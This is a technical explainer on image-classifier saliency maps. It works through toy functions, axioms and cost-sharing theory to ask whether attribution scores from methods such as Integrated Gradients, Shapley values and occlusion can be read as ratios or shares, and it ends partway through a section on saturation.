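# Can attribution values in saliency maps be read as proportional contributions?

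## What do the numbers in a saliency map claim?

A saliency map shows how much each pixel of an image mattered to the output of a machine-learning model. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that takes in the pixels' colour values and outputs one number for each possible class, such as "greyhound" or "soup bowl". The number for the class under study is the class score. An attribution method uses the network, the image and the class to assign each pixel a number, called its attribution or score. The map displays each pixel's score as a colour at that pixel's position, often red for pixels that raise the class score and blue for pixels that lower it. Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists half a dozen other names for these maps, including sensitivity map and pixel attribution map.

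Most people look at a saliency map to see where the bright patches are. Because the map consists of numbers, they can also ask whether a pixel with a score of 2 contributed twice as much as a pixel with a score of 1.

Saying how much a pixel contributed requires a point of comparison. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) observes that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare the outcome, at least implicitly, with what would have happened without the cause. A pixel cannot be missing, because the network needs a value in every position. Researchers therefore choose a baseline, a reference image whose values stand for absence. Black, grey and blurred images are common choices. The removal effect of a pixel or group of pixels is the change in the class score when baseline values replace the original ones.

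The ratios between attributions depend on which version of the class score is used. A network first computes a raw number for each class, the logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose a two-class network gives a logit of 4, which is a probability of 0.98. Removing one region lowers the logit to 2, and removing another lowers it to 0, so in logits the second region has twice the effect of the first. The corresponding probabilities are 0.88 and 0.50, so in probabilities the second region has nearly five times the effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey with a checklist for studies that use attributions, therefore includes the exact output in the first item of its checklist.

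### How the main methods get their scores

Here $f(x)$ is the class score of image $x$, $x'$ is the baseline and $\phi_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. The oldest method, which also needs the least compute, uses the gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the class score changes as pixel $i$ gets brighter. One backward pass through the network computes it for all pixels. Many maps show only its absolute value, which doesn't distinguish pixels where brightening raises the class score from those where brightening lowers it.

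Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the pixel's own value, $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$. This answers a different question from the gradient alone, as Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017) show in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* with an example about money. Let the capital after ten years be $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first produced 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second 10,000. The second investment therefore scores almost ten times as high as the first by gradient, but less than a tenth as high by gradient times input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that in images, multiplying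 by the input always gives a black pixel a score of 0, because its value is 0, however much the model depends on it.

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, replaces the single gradient by an average. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the image, takes the gradient at each step (20 to 300 steps in practice), and multiplies the average by the distance the pixel has travelled:

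$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Occlusion covers a pixel or patch with the baseline value, reruns the network and records the drop in the class score. It needs no gradients, and its attribution values are removal effects by construction. The map depends strongly on the size of the patch. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, only the larger grey squares produced a map that concentrated on the main subject of the photograph.

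Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are pixels. Suppose the pixels of the image are added to the baseline one at a time in some order. The Shapley value of pixel $i$ is the change in the class score when that pixel is added, averaged over all possible orders. An exact calculation for $d$ pixels takes $2^d$ evaluations of the model, so in practice people sample orders or treat whole regions as single players.

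Grad-CAM works further inside the network, usually at the last convolutional layer. That layer holds a stack of coarse grids, each recording where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to its cells, adds the weighted grids cell by cell, and sets negative sums to zero. The result is then stretched to the size of the image and, for display, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

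### Four readings of the same scores

A reader can take the scores as a ranking, where a higher score means only that the pixel mattered more. A reader can also take them as shares of a total, so that one region accounts for 30 per cent of the output, or as ratios, so that a pixel with twice the score contributed twice as much. The most demanding reading treats each score as a prediction, so removing a pixel with a score of 0.3 should lower the class score by 0.3.

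*Interpreting Interpretations* (Wang, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the differences with a toy model whose output is $2a + b$, where both inputs are 1. With a baseline of zero, removing $a$ lowers the output by 2 and removing $b$ lowers it by 1, so the scores should be in the ratio 2:1. A method that returned 10 and 1 would still rank the inputs in the same order. The table adds two more sets of scores, one that doubles the correct scores and one that adds 10 to each.

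| Scores of *a* and *b* | Ranked first | Share of *a* | Ratio | Predicted cost of removing *a* (true cost: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | *a* | 67% | 2:1 | 2 |
| 4 and 2 (doubled) | *a* | 67% | 2:1 | 4 |
| 12 and 11 (10 added) | *a* | 52% | 1.09:1 | 12 |
| 10 and 1 | *a* | 91% | 10:1 | 10 |

Multiplying all scores by the same positive number makes only the predictions wrong. Adding the same number to all of them preserves only the ranking and the differences between scores. *Absolutely Zero Evidence* (2018), a paper on the measurement of evidence, uses the standard example that 20 kelvin is twice as hot as 10 kelvin, but 20 degrees Fahrenheit is not twice as hot as 10, because the Fahrenheit zero is arbitrary. Similarly, saliency scores can be compared as ratios only if a score of zero means "contributed nothing".

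Offsets can easily enter a saliency map. Software that rescales a map so that its lowest score is 0 and its highest is 1 turns scores of 2, 4 and 6 into 0, 0.5 and 1, which changes the ratio between the last two from 2:3 to 1:2. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report such display steps, along with clipping, smoothing and taking absolute values. Some methods have an offset built in. RISE hides random parts of an image many times and scores each pixel by the average class score over the trials that left it visible. If each input of the toy model stays visible half the time, $a$ gets 2.5 and $b$ gets 2. Each score is half the true contribution plus 1.5, so the ranking is correct but the ratio is 1.25:1 instead of 2:1.

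When scores have different signs, their shares can be arithmetically correct but hard to interpret. Scores of 3 and −2, for example, sum to 1, so their shares are 300 per cent and −200 per cent. When scores are read as predictions, they can be mistaken for effects per unit. Sarpong and Commey report that published applied papers have taken a score of $\phi_i$ to mean that one more unit of the feature changes the output by $\phi_i$. If $a$ were 3 in the toy model, its Integrated Gradients score would be 6. Removing $a$ would lower the output by 6, but adding one unit to it would raise the output by only 2.

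### Proportionality, stated exactly

The question about twice the score concerns the ratio reading. For a group of pixels $A$, let $\phi(A)$ be the sum of their scores and $\Delta(A)$ the effect of the group on the class score, for instance its removal effect. Following Wang and colleagues, the scores are proportional if, for any two groups $A$ and $B$ whose effects are not zero,

$$\frac{\phi(A)}{\phi(B)} = \frac{\Delta(A)}{\Delta(B)}$$

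A single pixel counts as a group of one. The condition is equivalent to $\phi(A) = k\,\Delta(A)$, where the constant $k$ that converts effects into scores is the same for every group $A$ in the image. If $k = 1$, the scores are also correct predictions of the effects.

The mention of groups matters because scores can be proportional to the effects of removing single pixels but not to the effects of removing groups. Sarpong and Commey use the running example of the product $x_1 x_2$, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give each input a score of 1/2. Removing either input lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the two inputs have equal scores and equal effects. Removing both inputs also lowers the output by exactly 1, so the pair has twice the score of one input but the same effect. Reading the scores as shares would also be wrong, since each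 input has a share of 50 per cent but removing it eliminates the whole output.

### Three things called linearity

People often put the question as whether attributions are "linear", and the word has three meanings here that are worth keeping apart.

A model is linear if its output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, like $2a + b$. Image classifiers are not linear models, although they contain many linear steps.

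The linearity axiom requires that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attribution scores must be the same weighted sum of their scores. Integrated Gradients satisfies this axiom on every network it applies to, including nonlinear ones. It also did so on $x_1 x_2$, where proportionality failed, so proving that a method satisfies the axiom does not show whether its scores are proportional to anything.

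To test attribution scores experimentally, researchers remove groups of pixels, plot the drop in the class score against the summed attributions, and check whether the points fall on a straight line. Proportionality also requires that line to pass through the origin. The usual statistic, the correlation coefficient, cannot test this because it ignores offsets. The literature often uses the term loosely. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) describes the scores of different methods as often "proportional" in simple cases, while allowing their means and scales to differ with the baseline. Such scores agree only up to an offset and a scale factor, which is enough to compare differences between scores but not ratios.

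### What "contribution" could mean

The formula for proportionality leaves $\Delta$ undefined, and without a definition we cannot say whether one pixel contributes twice as much as another. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, classify 26 explanation methods partly by how they define it. Let $u(S)$ be the class score when only the pixels in the set $S$ keep their values, and let $D$ be the set of all pixels. $\Delta$ could be the effect of removing pixel $i$ from the full image, $u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\})$, which occlusion measures. It could also be the effect of adding the pixel to an empty baseline, $u(\{i\}) - u(\emptyset)$, or an average of the pixel's effect over many contexts between those extremes, as in Shapley values.

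For $2a + b$ the candidates agree. They differ when the inputs interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other, even if each candidate is calculated correctly. Suppose the model is $2a + b + ab$ and both inputs are still 1. Removing $a$ lowers the output by 3 and removing $b$ lowers it by 2, a ratio of 1.5. Adding only $a$ to the baseline raises the output by 2 and adding only $b$ raises it by 1, a ratio of 2. The Shapley values are 2.5 and 1.5, a ratio of about 1.67.

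Other candidates fall outside this family. In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) acknowledge that a feature's impact can be quantified in different ways, and choose to require that scores be proportional to the change in output when the feature changes. They prove that, for very small changes, a method that meets this requirement is either equivalent to the gradient or based on a worse approximation of the model. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020) instead makes importance proportional to how imprecise the prediction would be if the feature's value were unknown. That quantity has no sign, so it cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

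Averaging over contexts does not give a neutral answer either, because there is more than one way to average. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, the input that sets the minimum, while Shapley values split it equally. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". The scores also depend on the choice of baseline. In the product example, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the Integrated Gradients scores from 1/2 and 1/2 to 0 and 1, even though the model and input stay the same, because only $x_2$ now differs from the baseline.

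Wang and colleagues address the ambiguity by defining proportionality twice, once for pixels removed from the image and once for pixels added to the baseline. The same scores can satisfy one definition and fail the other. For $2a + b + ab$, with both inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0, scores of 3 and 2 match how much the output falls when each input is removed, while scores of 2 and 1 match how much it rises when each is added alone.

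## Which guarantees do attribution methods give?

### Linear models

In a linear model, almost every attribution method gives values in the correct proportions. Let the class score be $f(x) = c + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$, with fixed weights $w_i$ and a constant $c$. Replacing pixel $i$ with its baseline value $x_i'$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - x_i')$, whatever values the other pixels have. Occlusion measures this drop. The Shapley value equals it too, because adding the pixel changes the output by the same amount in every order. Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient between the baseline and the image by $x_i - x_i'$. The gradient is $w_i$ at every point, so the result is again $w_i(x_i - x_i')$.

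Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT reach the same result by a different procedure. LRP passes the class score back from the output layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to what each input added to that neuron's sum. DeepLIFT also runs the network on the baseline, and at each neuron it divides the change from the baseline instead of the value. A linear model has only one layer, in which pixel $i$ adds $w_ix_i$ to the score, so LRP assigns the pixel $w_ix_i$ and DeepLIFT assigns it $w_i(x_i - x_i')$. Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and single-pixel occlusion give the same attributions on linear models when the baseline is zero.

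Gradient times input and LRP can only use a baseline of zero, which matters when zero does not represent absence. In the handwritten digits that Ancona and colleagues used, the background had the value −1 and the stroke had the value 1, so zero was mid-grey. Suppose the model is $2a + b$, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and −1 represents absence. Removing $a$ lowers the output by 4 and removing $b$ lowers it by 1, but gradient times input gives 2 and 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input minus the baseline gives the correct values, 4 and 1.

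Even with a baseline of zero, the plain gradient doesn't give proportional contributions because it leaves out how far each pixel is from its baseline value, as in the example of the two investments. Its ratios are right only when all pixels are equally far from their baseline values.

The result above holds for baseline Shapley values, where a missing feature takes its baseline value, but not necessarily for other versions. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, examine a version that instead averages the model's output over the training examples that share the known feature values. They trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model ignored seven of the ten features, but this version gave those features non-zero scores. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten scores identical. After the noise, no two patients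 have exactly the same value of any feature, so any single value identifies the patient and therefore the output. The first feature added in each order then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature an equal share.

Several attribution methods can agree on a model that is not linear. Many networks use ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If such a network adds no constants, doubling the brightness of an image doubles the output. The gradient is then the same all along the line from a black image to the input, so gradient times input equals Integrated Gradients. Ancona and colleagues showed that LRP and DeepLIFT also match gradient times input on these networks. For $\text{ReLU}(a - b)$ with $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, all four methods assign 3 to $a$ and −1 to $b$. But removing $a$ lowers the output by only 2, while removing $b$ raises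 it by 1.

### Additive models and the general condition

An additive model gives each feature its own curve: $f(x) = c + h_1(x_1) + \dots + h_d(x_d)$. Removing feature $i$ lowers the output by $h_i(x_i) - h_i(x_i')$, regardless of the other features' values, so occlusion and baseline Shapley values are still exact. Integrated Gradients is too, because the average slope of a curve between two points, multiplied by the distance between them, equals the curve's rise.

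Gradient times input uses only the slope at the input being explained. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a)$, which rises from 0 to 1 and is flat from $a = 1$ onwards. Adding a second feature gives $\min(a, 1) + b$. At $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, removing either feature lowers the output by 1, and Integrated Gradients assigns 1 to each. Gradient times input and LRP both assign 0 to $a$ and 1 to $b$. DeepLIFT assigns 1 to each, provided that each feature has its own branch of the network.

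How far can a model depart from this form before the scores stop working? The answer depends only on the model's outputs with various pixels present or absent. As before, $u(S)$ is the class score when only the pixels in $S$ keep their values, and $D$ is the set of all pixels. The scores predict every removal by summation if, for every group $A$,

$$\phi(A) = u(D) - u(D \setminus A).$$

This holds if and only if the output is additive in the pixels that are present, meaning that for every set $S$

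$$u(S) = u(\emptyset) + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i.$$

Suppose the scores predict every removal. Removing all pixels gives $\phi(D) = u(D) - u(\emptyset)$, and removing only the pixels outside $S$ gives $\phi(D \setminus S) = u(D) - u(S)$. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves $\phi(S) = u(S) - u(\emptyset)$, which is the additive form. Conversely, if the output has the additive form, then $u(D) - u(D \setminus A) = \phi(D) - \phi(D \setminus A) = \phi(A)$.

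Proportionality also requires the output to be additive. If the scores equal the effects times a constant $k$, dividing them by $k$ gives scores that predict the effect of every removal, which is possible only when the output is additive. The equation $\phi(S) = u(S) - u(\emptyset)$ also shows that in the additive case, the effect of adding a group to the baseline equals the effect of removing it from the image, so the two definitions of contribution agree.

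The condition concerns one image and one baseline, so a model that is far from additive in general can still meet it on a particular image. But the condition is demanding. For an image divided into ten regions, ten scores must account for the effect of removing any of 1,023 possible groups of regions. Ancona and colleagues likewise write that one number per feature leaves too few degrees of freedom to capture interactions.

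Ancona et al. (2018) say a method satisfies Sensitivity-$n$ when the scores of any $n$ features sum to the change in output from removing them, and they also measure how closely methods meet this condition. According to their theorem, the methods they compare satisfy it for every $n$ only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. Their proof assumes that any nonlinear model has two features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. But $\min(a, 1) + b$ is nonlinear and has no such pair, and occlusion, Integrated Gradients and baseline Shapley values all predict its removals correctly. Checking pairs also can't establish that a model is additive. For $\max(a, b, c)$ with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero, removing any one or two inputs changes nothing, so scores of zero predict those removals correctly, but removing all three lowers the output by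 1.

### Single pixels and groups

An occlusion score is defined as the change in a model's output when a pixel or patch is removed. This guarantees that, in any model, removing a pixel or patch with twice the score of another changes the output by exactly twice as much.

The guarantee does not extend to groups. Take the model

$$a + b + m(1 - a)(1 - b)$$

with $a = b = 1$ and a baseline of zero. The last term is zero unless both inputs are missing. Removing either input therefore lowers the output by 1, for any value of $m$, and the occlusion scores are always 1 and 1. Removing both lowers the output by $2 - m$. With $m = 0$ the sum of the scores is right, with $m = 2$ removing both inputs has no effect at all, and with $m = -98$ it lowers the output by 100. Knowing every single-pixel effect exactly therefore sets no limit on the effect of a pair.

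Ancona and colleagues point out that an occlusion score, like an Integrated Gradients score, is a pixel's value multiplied by an average gradient. Occlusion averages the gradient along a line on which only that pixel changes and the rest of the image stays in place, while Integrated Gradients averages it along a line on which all pixels fade in together. In an additive model, the gradient for one pixel doesn't depend on the others, so the two averages are equal.

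### What the axioms fix

Designers often justify attribution methods with axioms, which are properties they can prove for a whole class of networks. These proofs don't guarantee that the scores are proportional to anything, though readers can easily assume they do because the proofs cover nonlinear networks.

Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and baseline Shapley values satisfy it. DeepLIFT and LRP do not, because they split the output one neuron at a time, so their scores depend on how the network is wired. Sundararajan and Najmi show the possible effect with Deep SHAP, which applies Shapley values one layer at a time. For the output $x_1x_2x_3$, with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero, the scores are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ first, and 1/2, 1/4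 and 1/4 if it multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$ first. The ratio of the first score to the second changes from 1 to 2 although the function is the same. The axiom rules this out, but it doesn't determine what the ratio should be.

Completeness requires the scores to sum to the model's output for the image minus its output for the baseline. Baseline Shapley values satisfy it because the successive changes in output add up to the whole difference, whatever order the pixels are added in. Integrated Gradients also satisfies it, because each very small step from the baseline towards the image changes the output by a sum of terms, one per pixel, and a pixel's score is the total of its terms over all steps.

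For networks with kinks, this argument needs stronger assumptions than it was first given. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that the function is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, object that Cantor's staircase, a curve that climbs from 0 to 1, meets both conditions but has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so adding up its slopes gives 0 instead of 1. They proved completeness for functions of limited steepness, which include common networks, provided the gradient exists at almost every point of the path. This condition fails for $\max(a, b)$ on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the gradient exists nowhere, so Integrated Gradients has no defined scores for that path.

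Completeness ties the scores to the units of the class score. If a set of scores is complete and its total is not zero, doubling every score breaks the axiom, and so does adding the same non-zero number to each. But completeness fixes only the total. For $2a + b$ with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero, scores of 1.5 and 1.5 are complete, although the contributions are 2 and 1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, write that completeness gives meaning to a score's magnitude, so that the score is the amount its feature contributed. Completeness alone can't justify that reading, because it is a single equation and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 scores.

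Completeness allows many different attributions, as Lerma and Lucas illustrate with the product $x_1x_2$. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input, but any other path between them also gives a complete attribution. A path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) can be drawn as a curve in a square, with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis. The score of $x_1$ is the area under the curve, and the score of $x_2$ is the area above it. The two areas always sum to 1, the whole output. The diagonal gives both inputs equal scores, and bending the curve can give $x_1$ any other score between 0 and 1, with the remainder going to $x_2$.

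Researchers have proposed many such paths for images. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) lists paths that gradually sharpen a blurred image, paths that avoid regions with steep gradients, and methods that average over many baselines or paths. In *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) call completeness necessary but not sufficient. They also prove that, under a few further axioms, the path determines how the total is divided. Under these axioms, completeness leaves open only the choice of path, including the baseline where it starts.

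The dummy axiom, which Sundararajan and colleagues call Sensitivity(b), gives a score of zero to any feature that the function never uses. This matters for ratios because it gives zero a meaning. RISE, which scores pixels by the average output when they are visible, violates the axiom. If the model $2a + b$ had a third input that it ignored, RISE would give that input a score of 1.5. However, the axiom covers only features that make no difference on any input. For $\min(a + b, 1)$ with both inputs at 1, removing either input leaves the output at 1, yet Integrated Gradients scores each at 1/2.

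The linearity axiom relates the scores of a combined model to those of its parts. Linearity alone does not constrain the ratio of two scores within one model, but a method that also satisfies completeness and the dummy axiom is exact on every additive model. Such a model is a sum of models $h_i$ that each use one feature. In each $h_i$, the dummy axiom gives all other features a score of zero, so completeness gives feature $i$ the whole change $h_i(x_i) - h_i(x_i')$. By linearity, these changes are the features' scores in the full model.

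When features interact, linearity limits disagreement between methods to the interaction terms. In $2a + b + ab$, methods that satisfy the three axioms must credit the first term to $a$ and the second to $b$, so they can differ only in how they divide $ab$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn compare the two main rules for dividing products of powers. With a baseline of zero, baseline Shapley values divide such a term equally among its features, while Integrated Gradients divides it in proportion to the exponents. For $x_1^{100}x_2$ with both inputs at 2, the output is $2^{101}$. The Shapley values are half each, and Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a hundred times as much as $x_2$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the equal division naive, given the form of the function. But setting either input to zero eliminates the whole output, so the equal division matches the ratio of the removal effects.

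### The proportionality axiom and its origin

The proportionality axiom, as Sundararajan and Najmi state it, requires scores to be proportional to the input values when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. It doesn't relate scores to the effect of removing an input.

The axiom comes from economics, where it concerns how to share costs fairly. Suppose one household orders 2 truckloads of gravel and another orders 1, and the cost of a joint delivery is the cube of the number of loads, so they owe 27 in total. The loads are identical, so it seems fair to charge the same price, 9, for each. The households then pay 18 and 9. Friedman and Moulin (1995) call this average cost pricing for homogeneous goods in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*.

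Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's 1974 method also covers goods that differ from one another. It scales all orders up together from zero and charges each unit of a good that good's average marginal cost along the way. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero uses the same formula, with pixels in place of goods and the class score in place of the cost. Inspired by Aumann and Shapley's work, Billera and Heath proved in *Allocation of Shared Costs* (1982) that exactly one procedure for allocating costs has all four of the desirable properties they list.

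The cost-sharing literature also contains the main rival to Aumann-Shapley pricing, the Shapley-Shubik method, which is the baseline Shapley value with a baseline of zero. Moulin (2002), in *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing*, relates both methods to simple ways of rationing a scarce good. Aumann-Shapley pricing corresponds to giving everyone the same fraction of what they claim, while Shapley-Shubik corresponds to serving people in random order until nothing is left.

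Each method has a property that the other lacks. The Shapley-Shubik method satisfies demand monotonicity, which means that if costs never fall when orders grow, a household that orders more never pays less. Friedman and Moulin showed that no method that is additive in the cost function and satisfies the dummy axiom can combine this with average cost pricing, the proportionality axiom. For example, Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of $\min(a, b)$ to the smaller input. With $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, the score of $a$ is 1. Raising $a$ to 3 increases the output from 1 to 2, but the score of $a$ falls to 0 because $b$ is now smaller. The Shapley value of $a$ rises from 1/2 to 1. Someone who expects a pixel's score to grow when the pixel increases the output would therefore have to give up the proportionality axiom.

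The reason for wanting the axiom is also less clear for images. A unit of brightness in one corner of a photograph is not equivalent to a unit in another, unlike truckloads of gravel, which are interchangeable. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that the axiom seems more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models, and that its value depends on the application.

### Do the axioms single out Integrated Gradients?

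Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods, which add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the image, are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, the dummy axiom, linearity and completeness. They then claimed that the straight line, which their method uses, is the only path that preserves symmetry. Symmetry means that two features get equal scores if swapping them never changes the function's output and they have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline.

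For the first step they relied on Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem about cost sharing. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that this theorem does not apply to networks. It assumes that costs never fall when demand grows and that nobody pays a negative share. In a network, a class score can fall when a pixel gets brighter, and attribution scores can be negative. Without those two assumptions, a path that doubles back also satisfies the four axioms. Such a path can produce a negative score for a function that never decreases, which an average over paths that never double back cannot do.

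A second uniqueness claim, by Sundararajan and Najmi, has the same gap. They derived Integrated Gradients from linearity, the dummy axiom, symmetry, proportionality and affine scale invariance, which means that changing a feature's units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change its score. In their proof, they write the network as the difference between two nondecreasing functions and apply cost-sharing theorems to each. But as Lundstrom and colleagues point out, a method can satisfy linearity and scale invariance and still give negative scores on those two functions, and the theorems don't cover such methods.

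Lundstrom and colleagues closed the gap by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that no pixel may have a negative score if the output never falls as pixels move from their baseline values towards their values in the image. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom are exactly those that average scores over one-way paths from the baseline to the image. Lundstrom and colleagues extended the result to common networks with kinks, wherever the scores exist. These path-averaging methods include Integrated Gradients, which uses one path, and baseline Shapley values, which average over all the paths that switch one feature at a time.

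The second step of the 2017 argument failed for another reason. Symmetry constrains the path only when two features have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline. Lerma and Lucas built a family of paths that are straight in those cases and curved otherwise. They call the construction artificial and see no reason to prefer it to a straight line, but it disproves the claim of uniqueness. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still repeats that claim.

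Lundstrom and Razaviyayn have since proved several corrected versions. Among methods that use a single one-way path, only Integrated Gradients satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance. Affine scale invariance allows a change of units that makes every pixel 0 in the baseline and 1 in the image. Symmetry then applies to every pair of pixels, because their values are equal at both ends of the path. All pixels must therefore change at the same rate, so the path is a straight line.

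Their other characterisations do not assume a single path. One combines linearity, scale invariance, completeness and non-decreasing positivity with the proportionality axiom. Another uses completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and symmetric monotonicity, which requires that if the output is everywhere at least as sensitive to one feature as to another, the first gets at least as high a score per unit of change. A third starts from the rule that splits the credit for a product of powers among the features in proportion to their exponents, and extends it to smooth functions by approximating them with polynomials.

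These theorems are sound, but none of their axioms covers what happens to the output when someone removes a pixel. The theorems show that anyone who wants certain properties has to use Integrated Gradients, and the proportionality axiom shows that those properties can conflict with proportional removal effects. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think there is unlikely to be a single best attribution method, and they expect other applications to require properties that rule out their method. Sarpong and Commey go further, saying that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

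Zhang and colleagues propose choosing the path independently of the network, by finding the most efficient way to transform random noise into the distribution of real images. In the ideal case, this gives Integrated Gradients with a different baseline for each image. They describe the result as canonical only relative to that choice of principle. The essay *Interpretability* defends Integrated Gradients for features inside a network because its scores remain consistent when the coordinates used to describe a layer change. The essay starts from Friedman's theorem, so its argument also has to deal with functions that can decrease.

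### One function, four ratios

The gravel delivery example shows how much the results of reasonable methods can differ. Let $f = (a + b)^3$, with $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and a baseline of zero. The output is 27 at the input and 0 at the baseline.

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1). At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, the sum of the inputs is $3\alpha$ and the gradient for either input is $3(3\alpha)^2 = 27\alpha^2$. Its average over the line is 9, so the scores are $2 \times 9 = 18$ and $1 \times 9 = 9$. The Shapley value of $a$ is the average increase in the output from adding $a$ first or second. Adding it first raises the output from 0 to 8, and adding it second raises the output from 1 to 27, so the average is $(8 + 26)/2 = 17$. The same calculation for $b$ gives $(1 + 19)/2 = 10$. Gradient times input uses only the gradient at (2, 1), which is 27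 for either input, so the scores are 54 and 27.

To see where the numbers come from, expand the cube:

$$(a + b)^3 = a^3 + 3a^2b + 3ab^2 + b^3 = 8 + 12 + 6 + 1$$

The 8 belongs to $a$ alone and the 1 to $b$ alone. The remaining 18 exists only when both inputs are present.

| Calculation | *a* | *b* | Ratio | Sum | Treatment of the shared 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 9 | 2 | 27 | 10 to *a*, 8 to *b* |
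| Baseline Shapley values | 17 | 10 | 1.7 | 27 | 9 to each |
| Removing each input alone (occlusion) | 26 | 19 | 1.37 | 45 | all 18 to each |
| Adding each input alone | 8 | 1 | 8 | 9 | nothing to either |
| Gradient times input | 54 | 27 | 2 | 81 | 30 to *a*, 24 to *b*, with the 8 and the 1 tripled |

The five calculations in the table are all defensible and arithmetically correct, but they give four different ratios, from 1.37 to 8. All five would agree if the function were $a + b$. Gradient times input gives the same ratio as Integrated Gradients because both multiply the inputs by a common gradient, but its scores add up to three times the output.

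No pair of scores can predict the effect of every removal, because the scores would have to be 26 and 19 and also sum to 27. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values correctly predict the effect of removing both inputs, but not of removing either one alone. Occlusion gives the correct effect for each input alone, but its scores overstate the effect of removing both by 18.

Sundararajan and Najmi discuss the same function with inputs of 5 and 1. Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of 5, while baseline Shapley values are 170 and 46, a ratio of about 3.7. They consider the Integrated Gradients result "a bit more principled" because it matches the ratio of the inputs. That argument is a good one in the case of the gravel bill. But removing each input alone lowers the output by 215 and 91, a ratio of about 2.4, so reading the 5 as a ratio of removal effects overstates that ratio by a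 factor of about two.

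## Why do the ratios fail in deep networks?

In a deep network, the class score often levels off once the evidence is strong, and the effect of one pixel depends on the others. Both distort the ratios between attributions. The ratios also depend on the baseline and on the output being explained, and the software that draws the saliency map can change them further.

### Saturation and thresholds

A function saturates when its output stops rising even as its input grows. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. At $x = 2$, its gradient and gradient times input are both 0, although resetting $x$ to 0 lowers the output by 1. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient between 0 and 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1.

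Partial saturation is harder to notice because it doesn't produce zeros. The sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ climbs from 0 to 1 in an S shape. For $\sigma(a) + \sigma(b)$ with $a = 4$ and $b = 2$, setting $a$ to 0 lowers the output by 0.48, and setting $b$ to 0 lowers it by 0.38. Gradient times input gives 0.07 for $a$ and 0.21 for $b$. Although $a$ has the larger effect, it gets a third of $b$'s score because the curve is flatter at 4 than at 2.

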